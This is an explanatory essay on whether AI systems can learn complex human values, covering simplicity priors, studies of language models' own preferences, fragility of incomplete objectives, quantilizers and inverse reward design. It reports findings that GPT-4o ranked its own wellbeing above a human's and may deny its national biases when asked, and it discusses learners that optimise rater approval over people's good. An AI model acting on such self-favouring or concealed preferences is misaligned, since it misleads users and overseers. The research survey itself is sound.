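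Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that complexity matters because an AI's preferences have to include something complicated, and nobody knows how to reliably put even something simple there. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them if anyone could build it, but friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle.

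Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper, where he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." He also denied that it is enough for a machine to answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person does. A machine could know that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre without knowing which goals would stay good if a superintelligence pursued them as hard as it could. Small flaws in a model's idea of how people reflect might grow into large differences in the result.

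Rob Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI, since programmers could always have made a system consult a person. Another participant pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is a short program too. Barnett thinks having the function inside a computer is considerably more useful. Others who agreed with him said that a person on the phone would be slow and would lack the context of the decision, while a language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning at every step.

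The texts support the MIRI researchers on whether AIs would understand values. Soares's abstract distinguished understanding values from acting on them years before GPT-4, and Barnett accepts the distinction. But the texts also support Barnett's claim that MIRI considered specifying values hard. The Arbital article on complexity says that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify", and the 2016 paper treats extraction as a separate problem. Bensinger reads the paper's remark as referring to finding the part of an AI that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals. His reading fits the surrounding discussion, in which an AI whose goal is to produce diamonds can no longer identify carbon when its theory of physics changes. Asking GPT-4 questions does not solve that problem, because getting an answer does not require finding anything inside the model.

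Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early. This makes it reasonable to be more optimistic about systems that consult a language model, whatever MIRI meant at the time. How much more optimistic depends on what the system is for. A shopping assistant with an ordinary person's judgement would be very useful to Ana. The same judgement may be too unreliable for an AI that rearranges the world, as in Cross and colleagues' railway junction, where an error about one setting out of four leads to a crash.

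In the replies, Bensinger grants that GPT-4's success is some evidence about how complex human values are, but he thinks it sets hardly any limit on that complexity, because GPT-4 can learn many very complicated things. He is right about description length, since a model with a trillion parameters could contain an extremely long account of human values. GPT-4's success is better evidence that ordinary text contains much of that account.

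Knowledge and motivation are also not completely independent. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system can have the concept of honesty without caring about it, but argues that current AIs acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection, by contrast, could not point our ancestors' desires directly at reproductive fitness.

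### Learning one person's values from little feedback

A learner can also use human-like concepts without taking its values from a language model. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, considered a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that similar acts are also wrong, but which acts it treats as similar depends on how it represents them.

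In the simplest case they derive, the learner has feedback on two actions and has to predict the score of a third:

prediction = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (v + d)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two scores, c is how similar the new action is to each of the old ones, d is how similar the old ones are to each other, and v is the variance. Suppose Ana gives −8 and −10 to two products that harmed animals. With v = 1, d = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the learner predicts 0.6 × (−18) / 1.5 = −7.2 for caged eggs. If the learner treats caged eggs as having little similarity to those products, so that c = 0.1, it predicts only −1.2 from the same feedback.

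Wynn and colleagues then tested learners on short descriptions of 50 actions that people had scored for morality. At each of 1,000 steps, a learner chose one of ten randomly picked actions and received a noisy version of its human score. The learners used similarity judgements from different language models, and those whose judgements were closer to people's learned faster, took fewer immoral actions while learning, and did better on actions they had not tried. The results also held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. The researchers describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

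By 2026 many systems were directly asking a language model what a person would pay for something. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the answers were consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates that Ana would pay at most £4 for free-range eggs and £2.50 for caged ones. It should also estimate that she would pay at most £1.50 to swap the caged eggs for the free-range ones. If it answers £3, no single utility function fits all three estimates, and an assistant's purchase may depend on which question it asked. Ford and colleagues conclude that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise such judgements. A language model's estimates may therefore be good priors about Ana, but they may not be an adequate substitute for evidence about her.

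A model could also score well on average while having learned mostly one group's values. Suppose 90% of the text on some question comes from a group in which 80% approve of an act, and the rest from a group in which 20% approve. If a model has no information about who is asking, its best estimate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% approval. That is 6 points too low for the larger group and 54 points too high for the smaller one. The larger error would not show up in tests that used only people from the larger group, or only cases that the two groups judge alike.

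### Whether models have coherent preferences of their own

A model can predict what people prefer and still make different choices itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied these choices in 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them, varying the order. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices:

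P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

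Coherent preferences needn't be simple. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so recording an arbitrary choice from each pair would take 124,750 bits. Any strict ranking of the outcomes is coherent, and a randomly chosen one takes about 3,770 bits (log₂(500!)). Coherence therefore makes the record of choices much shorter, but the ranking can still be arbitrary.

Coherent preferences needn't be good either. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that it may deny favouring any country's people if someone asks directly. This is some evidence for the MIRI researchers' distinction, since a model that can state the accepted view doesn't always choose in line with it. The estimates depend on a fitted curve, though:

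utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

On this curve, going from one life to two adds as much value as going from a million to two million. Few people would endorse that, and it makes "ten for one" hard to interpret as a considered view about how much American lives are worth.

Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, agreement among ten models about a moral question is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who thought about it separately.

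*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But the researchers found a gap between the models' stated choices and their behaviour, so high accuracy in predicting stated choices is weak evidence of what a model will work towards.

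Another 2026 study, *Incoherent Values?*, systematically changed the statements and checked whether models' preferences changed in the right direction. For example, a model that prefers no pain to mild pain should also prefer mild pain to severe pain. Current models were substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested. The paper recommends some scepticism about "emergent values" until models pass such checks almost every time.

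These results may be compatible. Most pairs in a varied list are far apart in value, so one rough ranking predicts most choices correctly. The ranking is least certain when comparing small variations on a single statement. A value learner would need to get these comparisons right too, because real decisions are often between similar options, such as two boxes of eggs.

### Values that models express in conversation

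Forced choices between imaginary outcomes are also unlike most uses of language models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied real conversations with Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to label the values that Claude's replies expressed in 308,210 conversations, mostly with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They found 3,307 distinct values and arranged them in a hierarchy with five broad groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

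The list is far longer than Frankena's eighteen entries or Schwartz's ten, but the length of any of these lists is a poor measure of complexity. The values are also those an assistant expresses in its work, which gives it more occasion to show thoroughness than, for example, parental love.

The list illustrates how few bits it can take to identify a concept. Picking one of its 3,307 entries takes log₂ 3,307, or about 11.7 bits, but the label is useful only to a system that already has the concept.

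### Simplicity inside a neural network

Language models are neural networks, which have a simplicity bias even if nobody gives them one. A single artificial neuron with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show this. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Of the 16 possible rules for turning two such inputs into one answer, only two give the same answer every time. Yet if we draw the weights and the constant at random from the same bell curve, the neuron follows one of those two rules about 55% of the time.

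Chris Mingard and colleagues studied the same tendency in whole networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^128 possible rules, nearly all of them complicated. The researchers found that the networks' bias towards simple rules can be strong enough to offset this imbalance. Training selects among rules that fit the data, and the bias helps to explain why networks with far more parameters than they need don't simply overfit.

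But simplicity in a network is different from shortness in a programming language. In Python, "a & b" (true if both inputs are true) and "a ^ b" (true if exactly one is) are equally long, but a single neuron can compute the first, while the second takes several. Conversely, networks can recognise cats, although no short rule for doing so is known.

Carlsmith distinguishes "re-writing simplicity", which measures how long a network's method is when rewritten as code, from "parameter simplicity", which measures how many parameters the network uses for it. He thinks training more plausibly favours parameter simplicity, because a network that uses fewer parameters for one task has more left for others. A prior of 2^(-K(H)) is therefore only a rough guide to what a network will learn, and training a network on Ana's choices does not amount to choosing that prior.

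The simplicity bias can also be harmful. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), also by Mingard and colleagues, explains that the bias helps a network predict new cases only if the data are simple in a similar sense. It probably makes predictions worse when the data are more random. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies several kinds of task, including some with tabular data, on which networks did better with a bias towards more complex functions.

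The danger for human values is that a network learns a simple rule that fits the training data for the wrong reason, like the network in Michaud and colleagues' grid world that checked only whether any block was visible. A network trained on people's ratings could learn to predict what raters approve of instead of what is good for them. These give nearly the same results as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The results differ for answers that look good but aren't, which raters misjudge.

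## Choosing a prior when the complexity of values is unknown

A programmer who gives a value learner an explicit prior doesn't know how long the best account of people's values is. She has to decide how much probability to give each description length and how to divide that probability among the accounts of that length. The basic simplicity prior, with weights proportional to 2^(-K(H)), sets both with one formula, but the evidence that values are complex is relevant almost entirely to the first decision.

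### Lengths and accounts

Suppose the programmer gives all descriptions of human values that are L bits long a combined probability of 1/(L(L+1)). This equals 1/L − 1/(L+1), so in the sum over lengths of n bits or more, everything cancels except 1/n. The probabilities for all lengths therefore add up to 1, and descriptions of 1,000 bits or more get 0.1%.

She could choose a heavier tail, for example by giving all lengths of at least n bits a combined probability of 1/(1 + log₂ n). The table compares the two priors. The second row assumes evidence that is nine times as likely if the account has at least 1,000 bits as it is if the account is shorter. This is as strong as the evidence from philosophers' disagreement on its most favourable reading. The last row assumes she divides the probability of each length L evenly among its 2^L possible descriptions.

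| | Tail of 1/n | Tail of 1/(1 + log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts of 1,000 bits or more | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| The same, after the evidence for complexity | 0.9% | 47% |
| All accounts of a million bits or more | 0.0001% | 4.8% |
| One particular account of 1,000 bits, before the evidence | 2^(−1,020) | 2^(−1,016) |

The heavier tail makes long accounts as a group about 90 times as probable, so the same evidence leaves the learner undecided instead of almost certain that values are simple. But it raises the log-probability of any particular 1,000-bit account by only about four bits. Even if the programmer put all the probability on accounts of that length, each would have a prior probability of only 2^(−1,000).

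Evidence that values are complex does not favour one theory over another of the same complexity. Two accounts of Ana's values might each be 1,000 bits long and differ in only one clause. In the first, she avoids eggs from caged hens, and in the second, she avoids eggs whose barcodes end in an even number. The evidence for complexity raises the probability of both accounts by the same factor. To favour the first, a learner needs evidence about people, such as what a language model has learned from their writing.

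Evidence that values are complex also gives little support to any particular complex theory, such as a philosopher's long list of duties. With the 1/n tail, a particular 100-bit theory starts about 2^907 times as probable as a particular 1,000-bit one, and the evidence for complexity reduces this ratio only to about 2^903. If we were certain that values are complex, we could reject every short theory as a complete account, but we would still not know which long one to accept.

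### Too simple or too flexible

Suppose products differ in 1,000 features, from the colour of the box to the treatment of animals, and Ana cares about ten of them. For each feature, the learner has data on eight of her choices between products that differed only in that feature. If she cares about a feature, she avoids it 90% of the time. Otherwise, she chooses at random.

If the learner gives each feature an even chance of mattering, the correct account of all 1,000 features starts with a probability of 2^(−1,000). Under the limit Sterkenburg derives, the learner's predictions could then be up to 1,000 bits worse than those of the correct account. If the learner gives each feature the true chance of 1 in 100, the limit is 81 bits. If it gives each a chance of one in a million, equivalent to the 20-bit penalty in the earlier example about rewards, the limit is 199 bits. For prediction alone,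 a prior that is too flexible can therefore be worse than one that is too simple.

The ranking changes if some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose missing a real concern harms Ana by 50 units and acting on an imaginary one harms her by 1, perhaps because she pays a few pence more to avoid blue boxes. The table gives the expected results.

| Prior chance that a feature matters | The learner acts on a feature if | Real concerns found, out of 10 | Imaginary concerns | Total cost |
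|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | it probably matters | 9.6 | 143 | 162 |
| 1 in 100 | it probably matters | 4.3 | 4 | 289 |
| 1 in 100 | the chance that it matters is above 2% | 8.1 | 35 | 128 |
| 1 in a million | it probably matters | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The flexible learner finds nearly every real concern but also fits a lot of noise. It works best to keep the accurate prior and account for the stakes in the decision rather than in the prior. This isn't enough for the steepest prior, which gives a real concern a probability of about 1 in 9,000 even after eight choices that all point the same way, so the learner would still ignore it at a threshold of 2%.

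### What happens to the goods left out

According to the fragility claim, missing one concern could cost far more than 50 units if the learner is powerful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this in a model of a robot that pursues an incomplete list of goods. They assume that:

- people always prefer more of each good
- resources are limited, so that more of one good eventually means less of another
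- the robot's objective rises with each good on its list and ignores the rest
- each good has some minimum level
- the robot keeps going until its objective is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.

If the robot settles on a final state, every unlisted good ends up at its minimum, because the robot could otherwise reduce it further to increase a listed good. This needn't be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people's total utility will fall below any given level if, in addition, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and the minimum of an unlisted good is low enough. This holds whichever goods are listed, as long as at least one is left out.

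For example, let x be Ana's savings and y the welfare of the hens. They share ten units of resources, so x + y can be at most 10, and total value is

(1 − 2^(−x)) + (1 − 2^(−y))

An even split gives 1.94, which is the best possible result. An assistant that knows only about savings will push y to its minimum.

| Lowest possible welfare of the hens | Ana's savings | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
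| −3 | 13 | −6 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,022 |

If the hens' welfare can't fall below zero, leaving it out loses about half the value. If their lives can become very bad, the loss has no comparable limit. The two goods here are added together, so values don't have to multiply to be fragile. In Wei Dai's example of a sum of values with upper limits, leaving most of them out did little harm because each could fall only to zero.

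Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot keeps every unlisted good at its present level, and its objective assigns the listed goods their correct value at that level, any gain by its own measure is a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid affecting things that nobody has told it about.

People can instead replace the list at regular intervals, each time naming the goods that would add the most value per unit of resources. At x = 8 and y = 2, a little more for the hens is worth 64 times as much as a little more for Ana, so people would now list the hens. This works if the robot changes the world slowly, lets people change its objective, and never reduces one good without using the resources for another. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A robot that combined both methods would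 eventually reach the best possible state.

This model is a good test of what happens when a list leaves something out. But Cross and colleagues report an objection from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that an objective can also respond to every good and still be simpler than people's real values. They therefore study an AI whose objective includes all the right goods but trades them off wrongly. It won't waste anything, but it may choose the efficient outcome that people like least. In their example, a restaurant's AI has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it spends its whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible.

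### Whether small errors are disastrous

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving out a value is a strange error to worry about when a system learns values from examples. Someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. A system that learns values from many examples will probably make smaller mistakes, just as one trained on photographs of faces hardly ever omits the nose. Grace adds that people's values differ even after reflection, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than leaving it to other people.

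Grace is right about errors that are small everywhere. If a learner's score for every outcome is within e of the true score, the outcome it picks is at most 2e worse than the best one, because it can overrate its choice by at most e and underrate the best outcome by at most e.

A learner that is accurate on almost all outcomes has no such guarantee, because it may be badly wrong about the rest. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, a catastrophic value function can pass any test that allows some errors, however rare, because it needs only a very narrow spike at the outcome people consider worst. They admit that this function isn't very natural. To estimate how likely training is to produce it, they would need a prior over value functions. A simplicity prior would be an obvious choice, but they point out that the estimate would then depend on the programming language.

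Grace also says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. The example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* comes close to one. The learned reward is correct except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where the learner adds a twentieth of the goal's reward. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and each visit to it takes 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal earns an average of 1 per step, but staying at the stepping stone earns 50 per step under the learned reward, so the agent never goes on to the goal. The error looks small next to 1,000, but it's fifty times what the agent could really earn per step.

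Her comparison with faces is also about typical results, whereas a powerful optimiser looks for extreme ones. Image-recognition networks give very confident labels to some patterns that look like static to people, so the picture with the highest "face" score might not be a face. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* makes a similar point about people. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians (who want only to reduce suffering) live in similar ways, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

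Experiments give Grace some support. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, an arbitrarily small mistake about how people make choices can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. But in its tests with several biases and environments, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model of human behaviour did. It is therefore reasonable to expect gradual improvement in ordinary use, though the tests didn't involve an agent powerful enough to seek out the learner's worst mistakes.

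Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information a fixed objective would need to be safe for such an agent. Their lower limit is

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and p is the highest average probability that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the backup outcomes the objective must include, since most outcomes a designer might name will turn out to be impossible. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think that for an AI that maintains a company's software, identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient set of backups might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

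The result depends on assuming that the value of one outcome tells a learner nothing about the value of any other. This is like dividing probability evenly among all accounts of a given length, and it makes values complex from the start. But if Ana dislikes cages for hens, she probably dislikes them for ducks too. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the number of backups could remain just as large, but a learner still can't generalise from one group to another.

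### Designs for unknown complexity

A programmer who can't decide between short and long models can combine them in a mixture. For example, she can give a quarter of the probability to each of four models: price alone, a few weighted features, a thousand possible features, and a neural network. Over any amount of data, the mixture's total log loss is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits higher than that of the best of the four. She doesn't need to estimate how complex values are, as long as one of the models can represent them reasonably well. But a model with a bad prior over its own parameters will still learn slowly inside the mixture.

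She can also reserve some probability for features she hasn't thought of. Say she gives 95% to plain thrift and 5% to "something is missing", which assigns probability one half to each of Ana's choices. If a free-range choice has a probability of 1 in 10 under thrift, each one multiplies the odds that something is missing by five. After two such choices, the probability that something is missing is 57%, whereas a named feature with a 20-bit penalty needed seven to become more likely than not. So the learner can find out that its account is missing a feature well before it knows which one to add.

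Robots can use a similar idea. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot carrying a coffee mug considers only its distance from the table. If a person pushes the robot to keep the mug upright, it might mistake this for a request about distance. To avoid this, the robot estimates how well its hypotheses explain the push and learns very little if none of them fits, though it still doesn't discover what the person wanted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) suggests that richer models might find the missing feature, but a single correction is very little data compared with the number of features that could be missing. Both methods allow for people's values being more complex than the robot's model of them, without assuming how much more.

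Inverse reward design, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treats a stated goal as evidence of what its designer wants. The central assumption is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. Every possible reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot concludes that it doesn't know how she feels about lava. If Ana says "buy the cheapest" while thinking of soap and rice, an assistant of this kind would not assume that she meant eggs as well.

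The robot may still cross lava when it is uncertain about the reward for lava. If it assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and 10, the average is 0 and it will take a short cut across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made it plan for the worst reward it considered plausible. It then reliably avoided lava in simple grid worlds, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, though it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain.

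A steep simplicity prior could undo this caution, because a reward function that ignores lava is shorter than any that accounts for it. The method needs a prior that leaves open what the rewards for unfamiliar things might be and gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one. The method can also be too cautious, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

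Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops such a method. Its only assumption about the true reward is that the learner has a prior over it and can feasibly update that prior, at least approximately. This assumption is substantial here because the prior determines which questions seem worth asking. If the learner assigns a 1 in 10 chance that Ana minds caged eggs, a truthful yes-or-no answer gives it 0.47 bits of information on average. If it assigns a one in a million chance, the answer gives about 0.00002 bits on average, so the learner will hardly ever ask.

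The number of questions a learner must ask also depends on how complex values are. If each of 1,000 features has an independent 1 in 100 chance of mattering, the learner needs about 81 truthful yes-or-no answers on average, even with perfectly chosen questions. If each chance is 1 in 2, it needs 1,000. Marklund and colleagues recommend that learners keep asking questions and updating their objectives as they act, instead of relying on an objective fixed in advance. Treating the answers as evidence of what people want also requires normative assumptions.

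Limiting how hard a system optimises is useful when its account of values may be wrong in unknown ways. Cross and colleagues suggest doing this with quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions instead of taking the best one. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 possible shopping plans, and its flawed objective gives the highest score to the one disastrous plan. A maximiser will choose that plan, while the quantilizer has a 1% chance of doing so. But if the objective is right and the highest-scoring plan really is the best, the quantilizer still has only a 1% chance of choosing it.

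Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, Goldilocks' Law. Some objective, combined with some limit on optimisation, will do better than the starting point however little information the designer can provide, as long as some of the default behaviours turn out better than others. These methods need no estimate of how complex values are, but they do need reasonably safe default behaviour. Grace thinks companies may choose such systems anyway, because customers would suffer from the side effects of an AI that pursued slightly wrong goals too hard.

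### Short procedures that point to long values

A programmer could also write a short procedure for finding people's values and let the system work out the result. This approach is called indirect specification. Examples include "Do what Ana would want after ideal reflection" and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, both of which the complexity-of-value thesis permits as "meta" solutions. One reader of the Arbital article took such a solution to mean giving the AI a detailed model of a human brain that it could keep consulting without understanding it. The model would be enormous, even though the instruction to consult it would be short.

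Critics can object that words like "ideal" hide the details the programmer was hoping to leave out. Someone has to decide what information Ana receives and in what order, how long she thinks about it, and which changes of mind count as learning instead of manipulation.

This objection is weak as a claim about length. Forty yes-or-no decisions about the procedure take 40 bits, while Ana's brain, or a detailed record of her life, could supply millions more. But a few bits can greatly change the result. Ana may become a vegetarian if she starts with a film about caged hens, or decide that she can't afford to care about them if she starts with her household budget. A simplicity prior gives little help in choosing between these starting points, because their descriptions are about equally long.

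Grace accepts that a person's conclusions may depend on fairly arbitrary features of how they reflect. She sees this as a reason to tolerate an AI with slightly different values, since those might be the values of someone you could have become. If Ana would be content with any of those outcomes, the details of the reflection procedure matter less. Ana may not be content with all of them, but she can at least reject some procedures in advance, such as one that keeps her awake until she agrees.

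Indirect specification therefore assumes that good reflection has a fairly short description, but it makes no assumption about how long a description of people's values would be. It still needs a prior over values. Nobody can yet run ideal reflection on a computer, so a system with this goal would have to predict what Ana would conclude about the hens.
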